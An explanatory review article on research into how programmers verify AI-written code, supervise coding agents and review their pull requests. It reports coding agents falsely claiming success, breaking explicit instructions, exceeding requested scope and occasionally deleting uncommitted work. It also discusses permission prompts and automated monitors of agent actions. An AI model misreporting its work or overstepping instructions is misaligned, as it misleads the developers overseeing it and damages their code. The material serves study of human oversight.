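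One program had no highlights. In another, the researchers highlighted tokens that Codex had given a probability below 0.694. In the third, they highlighted tokens that people were likely to edit. To find those tokens, they had asked other programmers to repair the same code, six for each program, and marked every token that at least four of the six had changed. The two methods highlighted almost the same amount of text, and the researchers varied which program had which kind of highlight.

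| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens people had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Participants were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones (p = 0.003). The evidence that they were also faster with edit-based highlights than with plain code was weaker (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be chance, so the study does not show that either kind of highlight leads to more correct code.

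The edit-based highlights helped because they marked code that needed changing. One program was supposed to write numbers in base 7 but added an unwanted 0 to every answer. The edit-based method highlighted only that 0, and deleting it was enough to pass the tests. The probability-based method highlighted words such as `class`, `if` and `return`, which were correct. One participant called its highlights "noise" and "completely ignored" them.

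The edit-based highlights also changed what people did. Participants kept 35% of the highlighted tokens, but 54% of the same tokens when they saw the code without highlights. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 74% with highlights and 77% without, so colouring code isn't enough by itself to make programmers change it.

This was a best case, because an assistant can't ask six people to repair a suggestion before showing it. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that a company could instead train a model on its records of how programmers edit suggestions. But they note that those records don't include faults that programmers overlook. A model trained on the records would tend to highlight the errors people already catch.

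Highlights also can't mark missing code. Even without the unwanted 0, the base-7 program still mishandled one unusual case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights submitted it with that bug, about the same share as in the other two groups, but they did so sooner. Several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct, so some may have shifted their trust from the code to the highlights.

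### Explanations

Participants in that study also wanted to know why the tool had highlighted something. However, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that experiments with AI advice in other fields have found that explanations can make people rely on the advice more, whether or not it is right.

In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) asked 173 programmers to solve a JavaScript problem alone, then showed them an AI solution and let them revise their own. Participants' final programs resembled the AI solution more closely if it had comments, whatever their level of expertise. The experiment measured how much participants relied on the AI solution, not how well they judged it, so it can't show whether the comments helped anyone recognise good code.

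*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* measured how well programmers judged assertions without comments and assertions with comments that were accurate, too strict, too loose or plain wrong. Overall, comments didn't improve programmers' judgement, and the poor comments only made them more confident.

Even an accurate comment may not help, because it can repeat the code's mistake in English. In one of the paper's examples, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The faulty assertion ignores pairs of equal numbers, so it gets the list [2, 2] wrong. An accurate comment might read "some pair of different numbers is closer than the threshold". That sounds like what the programmer asked for, and she has to notice that "different" shouldn't be there.

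### Generated tests

Tests can repeat a mistake too. Suppose an assistant has written the faulty function for detecting clashes between room bookings, and the programmer asks it for tests. If it treats the code as the definition of a clash, it may write a test that expects two bookings for 9:00–10:00 *not* to clash. The test passes, which gives her another reason to trust the faulty function.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives a real example of a model whose test expected "false" when it worked from faulty code and "true" when it worked from the corrected code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models generated from faulty code exposed the fault by failing on the faulty version and passing on the corrected one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before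 answering, tended to write more tests that confirmed the faulty behaviour.

A better way to use generated tests is to let the programmer decide what the right answer is. TiCoder, described in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), has a model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. It then shows the user one such input with a possible output, which she marks "yes", "no" or "undefined". If one version of the clash function accepted identical bookings and another rejected them, TiCoder could have her decide whether two 9:00–10:00 bookings clash. She can do that without reading any code, and TiCoder then discards the candidates that don't match her answer.

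*Intent Formalization* (2026) reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-generated code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and with less mental effort. This is good evidence of better judgement, though from a small group working on benchmark problems. The method also requires the candidates to differ. If they all contain the same mistake, no input will separate them, and nothing will prompt TiCoder to ask about it.

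### Several suggestions side by side

Programmers can also compare alternatives themselves. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of presenting them. Its 18 participants, mostly students, did two security-related tasks with an ordinary assistant that offered up to five complete versions of the code, and two with the HiLDe tool, which highlights a few places where a different choice by the model would significantly change the program. At each place, the user can open a list of options with a short explanation of each.

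Five people using the ordinary assistant took repetition as a sign of correctness. One of them, after seeing the same pattern in several versions, called it "the only true way to do this". Everyone who did the password task with this assistant stored passwords insecurely. HiLDe's lists included safer methods, designed to make passwords slow to guess.

Participants' code had an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant, or 31% fewer with HiLDe (p = 0.01). Yet they were about equally confident in their code, at 4.4 out of 5 with HiLDe and 4.5 with the ordinary assistant. They took an average of 76 seconds to accept a suggestion with HiLDe, compared with 36 with the ordinary assistant, so part of the benefit may have come from slowing them down.

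HiLDe's lists didn't lead participants to every safe answer. One task was to open files only if they were inside `/safedir`, as in the experiment by Perry and colleagues. HiLDe users often chose an option that handles `..` in a path, but none used the function that also follows symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to files elsewhere. One participant handled both, using the ordinary assistant and the documentation.

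Because HiLDe combines highlights, alternatives and explanations, the study can't show which of them helped. Both groups also got alternatives, so the study doesn't show whether several suggestions are better than one.

### Watching the values

Live programming instead displays the values in a program as it runs, next to the lines that produced them. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave eight people an editor with this display and nine an editor without it. Everyone saw the same five AI suggestions for each of two tasks. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, returning the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five suggestions handled ties correctly.

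Three people without the display submitted a wrong program for this task and thought it was right. One of them had chosen a suggestion partly because of its comments, the first of which wrongly stated that the code resolved ties alphabetically. All eight people with the display recognised the problem, five of them by noticing in the displayed values that two pairs had the same count.

On the other task, which involved a table of data about dogs, three people without the display ran out of time before they finished checking the suggestions, while nobody with the display did. The researchers call this under-reliance, though running out of time isn't the same as rejecting good code.

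For each task taken separately, the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Across the tasks, five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had it (p of about 0.03 by an exact test). This comparison was chosen after the results were known, so it is only a hint that the display improved judgement. The display didn't noticeably raise confidence. On the letter-pair task, the people without it were, if anything, more confident that their program worked on the example they had tried.

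Seeing the values doesn't guarantee a good check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* notes that some studies report inspecting data by eye as a successful check, while others report it as a source of overconfidence in wrong results. The display also shows values only for the input the programmer has chosen. In the letter-pair task, the researchers supplied a string containing a tie, which a programmer working alone might not have tried.

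## What changes when an agent does the whole task?

Highlights and live values help a programmer judge code while she is working on it. But an agent may edit a dozen files before she reads any of them, so she makes fewer decisions about individual suggestions and more about the whole job. She decides what to delegate, which actions to allow, when to step in, and whether to accept the finished change.

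Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. A model read the transcripts, listed the main decisions in each and attributed them to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. Many faults, such as the comparison in the booking function that misses identical bookings, come from decisions about how to do the task.

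Users still need to know their subject. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in success backed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% when the user was rated intermediate or better. However, models rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly might therefore have lowered the user's rating.

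### One session, step by step

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) introduced participants to the agent in Cursor with a small Python game about sorting balls into containers. The prompt was to raise the number of containers to 6 and "the maximum number of balls in each container to 5", and to test the changes.

A mismatch between expectation and result can start with the prompt, before the agent has done anything. The researchers' script described this prompt as changing "the number of balls to 5", which isn't the same as changing how many a container can hold. Someone who wanted more balls might get bigger containers. The agent could ask which the programmer meant, but *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns (a turn is one prompt and the work that follows it).

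Next, the agent looks for the code to change. Cursor starts from the open file and can search the others. If the rule for winning the game is in a second file and is still based on the old numbers, the agent has to find that file too. The programmer can see which files the agent opens, but she may not notice if it misses one.

The agent may then need permission to act, depending on its settings. In the manual mode described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The programmer can approve a request to start the game with little thought, but a request to delete all saved games so that the test starts cleanly needs more care, because the changed code would not show the loss. If she has turned these requests off, she has to notice the command and interrupt it in time.

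In the demonstration, the agent edited the code and ran the game, and the script's conclusion was that "it seems to be working". But a game can start and still be impossible to win. If the agent reports that it has made and tested the changes, the programmer may take "tested" to mean that it played a game to the end. She could then find both new numbers in the changed lines and commit the change while the winning rule is still out of date.

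### Requests change as the work proceeds

Programmers seldom get what they want from one prompt. *Programming by Chat* analyses 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions with Cursor and Copilot. Programmers asked for something new in only 6% of the messages. They asked for adjustments to code already under way in a quarter, reported a failure in 24%, and told the assistant in 7% that its code ran but wasn't what they had meant. Some corrections were only three words long ("Nope, still gray").

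The programmers also handed over much of the diagnosis. They tended to describe symptoms, such as a table that didn't update until they refreshed the page, and left the assistant to find the cause. In 4% of messages they asked it to check code or the output of a running program.

A forecast based on the first prompt therefore covers only part of the work. Judging whether the result matched the programmer's expectation is also hard, because her expectation may have changed when she saw the first version. These sessions probably involved more step-by-step steering than usual, since the researchers left out command-line agents. Two thirds of the projects had only one contributor.

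Some programmers write their standing expectations in a rule file, which the agent receives with each request. Dong, Sampath and colleagues studied 91 of these files at a large technology company (*From Correctness to Collaboration*, 2025). In them, programmers told agents to stick to the task, run tests before finishing, ask when unsure, and get a plan approved before carrying it out.

### What programmers object to

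Agents often break such rules, according to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed 20,574 sessions that programmers had saved in public projects. They combined the first release of Baumann and colleagues' data with a newer collection from the source used for *Programming by Chat*, so the sessions in the three studies partly overlap.

Tang and colleagues counted a mismatch only if the programmer objected to something or corrected it later in the conversation. They had GPT-5.4 read whole sessions, because a complaint in the eighth turn may refer to an instruction in the third. The model had to support each mismatch with quotations. In a second pass, it rejected nearly half of its 29,896 findings, including some where the programmer didn't seem to mind what it had flagged. Two people checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 findings and judged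 93% of those 200 genuine.

A mismatch could take more than one form:

| What the agent did | All sessions | In an editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the programmer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 12% | 13% | 9% |
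| Did more than it was asked | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Ran a malformed or misdirected command | 3% | 2% | 4% |

In one case where an agent broke an instruction, the programmer had asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. When agents misreported their work, they usually claimed success too early. An agent would say that an upload, a test or a new feature had worked, and the programmer would reply that it hadn't.

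The table ranks complaints, so it omits errors that programmers didn't notice and may omit small ones they fixed by hand without mentioning them. A broken instruction is easier to spot than faulty code because the programmer knows what she asked for. Faulty code may therefore be more common than 18% suggests. The table also omits false reports that nobody checked, which are the most likely to mislead a programmer.

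Between February 2025 and April 2026, mismatches per message fell, while false reports and broken instructions made up a growing share of them. Because mismatches became less frequent overall, the growing share of false reports doesn't necessarily mean that agents misreported their work more often. The rise in that share was not statistically significant within either editor sessions or command-line sessions, and it may come partly from the growing number of command-line sessions, where false reports were more common. The share of broken instructions rose significantly in both groups.

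Conversations showed only 9% of mismatches being resolved, perhaps because people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. In 91% of those resolved cases, the agent fixed the problem after the programmer objected. The programmer took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. The 3% figure understates how often agents correct themselves, because a mistake that an agent fixes before anyone complains doesn't count as a mismatch. Claude made several such corrections in the project examined in *Between the Commits*.

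In nine in ten mismatches, the programmer lost only effort or trust. About 8% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 of the 16,118 did damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting uncommitted work. These proportions are rough because the model's severity ratings matched human experts' ratings only 64% of the time.

### A lighter workload and demanding supervision

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, November 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Half of them used agents daily, and the median respondent had been using them for a year.

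Respondents differed widely in how much independence they gave their agents. Differences between people explained 28% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. Of the respondents, 59% worked without an agent when doing the job themselves would be quicker or easier, and 51% did so when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

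Most respondents (83%) said agents reduced their workload, and 72% said agents made coding more enjoyable. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The three most demanding were:

- understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%)
- keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%)
- dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%)

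Half of all respondents both reported a lighter workload and rated at least five activities as this demanding. These answers are compatible because the total amount of work can fall even if what remains takes more concentration. Of the 128 people who rated at least five activities as this demanding, 79% said agents reduced their workload, compared with roughly 90% of the others. One respondent said that moving from writing code to reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels".

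The 83% reflects what these developers felt, and nobody timed them. The relief may be real, since METR's later trial also leaned towards a time saving. But developers can easily overestimate a saving if they remember the typing they were spared and forget the scattered minutes they spent supervising the agent.

False reports of completion also make it harder to judge how much work an agent has saved. In the survey, 41% of respondents said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. The same share often saw over-engineered solutions, and 39% often saw plausible but incorrect output. Suppose an agent reports success after ten minutes, and the programmer finds a missing part the next day and spends an hour on it. If she thinks of that hour as a separate job, she will remember the original task as taking ten minutes.

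### What it means for code to survive

One way to judge agents without asking for opinions is to measure how much of their code people keep. Baumann and colleagues replayed agents' edits in order and followed each line to the programmer's commit. In the first release of their data, in April 2026, which covered about 6,000 sessions, 44% of the lines written by agents reached a commit. By September the data covered almost 18,000 sessions, and the share had risen to 59%.

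Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and later replaces 10 of them itself. The programmer deletes 30 of the other 90 before committing. The 60 surviving lines are 60% of everything the agent wrote, but 67% of what it finally offered. The 44% and 59% are percentages of everything the agent wrote, so lines it replaced itself count as lost. Of what the agent finally offered, 65% survived in the September data.

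The rise from 44% to 59% doesn't show how much agents improved in those months. The number of projects more than tripled, and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%, so the later figure covers different people and a different mix of tools. The 59% figure may also be too high, because sessions in which a programmer abandons everything the agent wrote and commits nothing are left out of the data.

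The survival of an agent's code is a measure of how much programmers rely on it, but they sometimes delete code that was useful. A programmer might ask for a short script to track down a fault and delete it once she has found the cause, or have the agent try two designs and keep one. Programmers could also retype an agent's idea in another form, but this seems to be uncommon. When the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 of the deleted passages did not reappear in the commit in any form.

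Bad code can survive too. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65% of its lines survived, compared with 56% where the person and the agent both contributed. But an automatic scanner flagged 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in the first group, about three times the 0.15 in the second. Programmers may have kept more of the code in the first group because they looked at it less closely, though Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's work may also have been better suited to those tasks.

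In sessions where people wrote all the committed code themselves, the rate was 0.12, but the comparison with this group is less reliable than it looks. The rate for all commits was 0.13, so the mostly agent-written commits can have contained no more than about 6% of the lines, even though they came from 41% of the sessions. Some of the other commits must have been very large. If they included many imported or automatically generated files, the scanner may have found few problems per line for reasons unrelated to who wrote the code.

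The researchers define "vibe coding" as sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the code, whether or not anyone read it. Users objected to the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts in these sessions, about as often as in the others. Many users were therefore at least looking at the results.

### Approving and interrupting

A programmer can follow an agent's results closely and still approve the actions that produce them with little scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Baumann and colleagues found a similar concern with plans. The step in which an agent finishes planning made up only 0.1% of its actions but was the last action in 15% of the turns that users interrupted.

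If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive person would approve 97, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice the harmful requests, Anthropic had a research firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the firm replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

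The testers refused dangerous commands 13.6% of the time. Someone who approved 97% of requests at random would refuse 3% of the dangerous ones, so the testers were paying some attention, but not much. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue made this worse, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh.

The testers' own files were not at risk, and people might read more carefully when their files are. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automatic check. But the survey by Wu and colleagues, who have no such product to promote, also suggests that people approve actions without reading them closely. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 67% of the others.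 That difference could easily be due to chance.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% with experience, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the same Anthropic study.

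Anthropic sees this as a sensible change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong instead of approving each step. They may instead have become complacent after seeing many harmless requests and few bad outcomes.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for the first reading than it seems. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it when the agent asks for approval, but someone who has turned off approval requests has to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore nearly double without anyone watching more closely. The figures also compare new users with those who kept using the tool, and people who gave it up may have supervised it differently.

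Programmers reject many plans and object to about half of the agents' turns, so they do supervise the direction of the work. In the survey, the most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than it was asked to (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer, but they are also harder to catch by watching, because a command can delete a folder before the programmer has finished reading it, whereas a misunderstanding often stays visible in the plan or the result.

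Letting an agent run is more sensible if it can't do much harm, for example because it works on a copy of the project and has no access to passwords. Among respondents, 53% restricted their agents' access. But Wu and colleagues found no significant link between giving an agent more independence and using any of the safeguards they asked about. Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review.

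Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The evidence suggests that developers have sensibly changed their strategy for supervising the direction of the work, but their handling of the side effects of individual actions looks more like complacency.

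Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions instead of the user. In the experiment, the second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. By then she may be out of practice at reading the requests, and they are more likely to be risky than the ones she used to approve.

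## Can human review keep up with machine-written code?

A second model may now approve an agent's individual actions, but a colleague often still reviews the finished change before it is merged into the shared code. That review works as oversight only if the colleague has time to read the change, understands it well enough to spot problems, and has the authority to reject it.

Companies once put much more effort into each review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) describes the inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, in which a trained moderator led a small team through the code with checklists. Code passed only after the team had verified every correction. Fagan reported that inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing began. Teams later gave up much of this rigour for speed, and a reviewer now usually reads a pull request alone,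 between other tasks. Before AI assistants, reviewers could keep up partly because their colleagues also needed a long time to write the code.

### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company with several hundred engineers and no cap on their use of AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Their data covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

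The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Some of that rise may have had other causes, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. They are more confident that AI increased output than they are about the size of the increase, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

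Pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and they were longer, with the median growing from 35 changed lines to 61. The company coped mainly by having people review a smaller share of them:

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
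|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

These percentages don't show that the total amount of human review increased. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 at the end of the period. If the starting shares applied in early 2025, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

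The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code closely and found nothing to say, or an AI reviewer may already have made the point. But reviewers probably did not read all the additional pull requests as closely.

The remaining human reviews didn't get faster. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours in total before the rush, at least 114 at the peak in 2025, and at least 73 in 2026. The company-wide figure improved in 2026 only because more changes skipped this kind of review,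 so the improvement doesn't mean that reviewers had caught up.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-labelled pull requests opened more bug fixes in the following week, but also more new features, by nearly the same margin. However, these measures count only faults that somebody noticed, and people who read less of the code will notice fewer. AI use was also linked to a larger rise in bug fixes (2.6 times as many per developer) than in pull requests overall (1.8 times). The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code, because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

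Public projects seem to have moved in the opposite direction. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined agents' pull requests on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of those that were merged had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests by people. But for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' pull requests get independent review more often than people's if that developer counts as an independent reader, and less often if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

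### How better code can let more faults through

The numbers in this example are invented. A team makes 1,000 changes in a year, of which 10% are faulty, and its reviewers catch 60% of the faults. So there are 100 faulty changes, and 40 get through. Later, AI writes most of the team's code, and only 2% of changes are faulty. But the team now makes 5,000 changes a year, and its hurried reviewers catch only 30% of the faults. There are again 100 faulty changes, but now 70 get through.

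faults that pass = changes × share faulty × (1 − share caught)

40 = 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.40

70 = 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.70

Now 1.4% of changes carry an undetected fault into the shared code, down from 4%. A team that tracks a rate like this will see it improve even as the number of undetected faults rises by three quarters. The falling share of reverts at the company is consistent with this pattern but doesn't show that it occurred there.

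The lower catch rate is plausible if the reviewers' hours stay the same. With 500 hours a year, they have 30 minutes for each of the 1,000 changes but only six for each of the 5,000. They also catch faults less often, down from about one change in 17 to one in 167, which makes automation bias harder to resist.

To get back to 40 undetected faults, the reviewers would have to catch 60% again, or AI would have to reduce the share of faulty changes to about 1.1%. The team may not think either is worth the effort. It gets five times as many changes with 1.75 times as many undetected faults, which may be well worth it for page layouts but far too risky for payments.

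### What would persuade a reviewer?

More time helps only if the reviewer can work out what the code should do and whether it does it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. To approve AI-written changes, 61% said they need more evidence than for human-written ones, 28% said about the same and 11% said less.

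| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| I have checked enough when tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| I have checked enough when I can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If I can't verify one part in time, I block the change | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If I can't verify one part in time, I approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Unclear ownership would make me stop reviewing | 14.6% | 29.3% |

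For difficult logic, 65% of respondents said they run or inspect tests when AI wrote the code, compared with 52% when a person wrote it. They use the tests to investigate but are less willing to accept passing tests as a reason to approve an AI-written change. That is sensible, since AI-written tests can repeat the code's mistakes.

Reviewers also lose a source of information when code has no human author, because the person who prompted the AI may not be able to explain it. When a colleague has written a difficult piece of logic, 71% of respondents ask for clarification, but only 50% ask the person who prompted an AI to write it.

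These answers are self-reports. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers proposed revisions labeled as coming from a person or from AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on whether developers accepted a revision, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

At the company with the doubling target, AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones, so reviewers may have read them a little more closely. Yet the share of all pull requests that got any written comment fell by nearly half. Reviewers can want more evidence for each AI-written change and still ask for less when they have twice as many changes to review.

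### Who pays for the review?

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of surveyed reviewers had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem for 61%, including 26% who called them a major one. The number of respondents, their countries and their experience match those in *Plausible Is Not Enough* exactly, so both papers appear to draw on the same survey and don't confirm each other independently.

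One respondent objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". If the author doesn't explain the change, test it or divide it into manageable parts, the reviewer has to do that work or approve the change without it. Rahman and colleagues call the work passed on to the reviewer "reviewability debt".

Many reviewers set conditions before they start. Two thirds want an AI-written change to pass its automated tests first, and 57% want a clear description. Common reasons for postponing or skipping a review are a vague, generic AI-written description (65%), a very large change that the author hasn't divided up (51%) and missing tests (51%). Even if the tests pass, reviewers are warier of AI when a change is described as reorganising code without altering what it does. 52% would probably accept such a change without further explanation if a human wrote it,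 but only 20% would if AI did. The question about AI always came second, which may have exaggerated the difference.

Open-source projects have begun to set written conditions for AI-assisted contributions. Hora and Robbes, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, found policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Most of the policies allow AI, but 74% require human involvement and 51% require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Survey respondents also proposed limiting how many AI-written pull requests one person can have open and requiring evidence suited to the change, such as a plan for undoing a database change.

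Stricter conditions can also keep out people who would have learned from the review. Afroz and colleagues, also cited there, estimate that AI-generated contributions lowered the merge rate of one-time contributors by about 18%. Many reviewers in the survey seem to want to give newcomers a chance. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output and might not stay, 56% would ask the person to show that they understood the change, and 20% would close an imperfect submission with a standard message.

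A volunteer who maintains an open-source project can usually close a pull request without justifying it to an employer. An employee has less freedom when the company measures success in merged pull requests, because every refusal counts against the target. Reviewers at the company in the 28-month study may have felt this pressure, but they don't seem to have approved everything. The share of pull requests that eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%. The records don't show how many of the unmerged pull requests reviewers refused and how many their authors abandoned.

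### AI as a reviewer

AI could help review code changes when people can't read them all carefully. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported some that didn't exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

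In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged and missed the other half, which caused problems that people later reported. Each agent read the original pull request, without being told that it contained a bug, and ranked its findings by severity.

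The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases. It found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Opus 4.6, from five months earlier in February 2026, found 47.7% overall. A review cost about three dollars and took ten minutes.

In the invented example, an agent that caught 64.2% of the faults the reviewers missed would reduce the 70 undetected faults to 25. If it also caught 79.6% of the faults the reviewers had found, it would leave 31 undetected without any human review. Six minutes of reading per change would therefore catch few additional faults. But that calculation assumes the agent does as well on the team's code as on the benchmark, which it may not.

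The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private code bases at one company. Only 23% of the bugs in that code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. A reviewer had to know something about the rest of the project or run the program to recognise the others.

The benchmark also includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it can't show how many remain or whether agents are better reviewers than people. Half the bugs were chosen from human reviews, which is why Yang and colleagues report that people alone caught 50%. The 82.1% they report for people and the best agent together is that half plus the 64.2% of the other half that the agent caught.

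Unimportant or mistaken findings don't lower an agent's score much either, as long as the known bug is near the top of the list. The best agent reported about six findings per pull request. At that rate, a team with 5,000 pull requests a year would get about 30,000 findings, and someone would have to decide which ones mattered.

Agents can fall for plausible explanations, as people can. In one pull request for Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every model accepted it. Agents opened the file containing the bug in 96% of runs but identified the bug in only 56%, so most failures came from misjudging code they had opened. Only 8% of their steps ran any code.

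Even a good AI review may not make its reader a better reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. They also didn't save time or become more confident. The AI reviews drew their attention to particular places in the code, which helps only if the serious faults are in those places.

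The benchmark results suggest that people and agents could divide the work of code review. Agents did relatively better on severe bugs and reliability problems, while people did relatively better on problems that make code hard to maintain. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, conclude that companies should let AI both write and approve changes only when the changes are narrow and an error would do little harm.

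### Proof instead of reading

Formal verification could reduce how much code people have to read. Someone states a property of the program in mathematical terms, and a proof shows that it holds for every input the property covers, whereas a test shows only what happens for one input. A small program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

Until recently such proofs needed too much expert labour for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it found. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size,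 but not that the library calculates the right answers.

People still have to check that the proved property is the one they wanted. The faulty room-booking function, for example, misses the clash between two bookings for exactly the same hour. If the programmer or the model writes the function's mistaken definition of a clash as the property to prove, Claude could produce a valid proof that the function satisfies it, even though the function would still allow the room to be double-booked.

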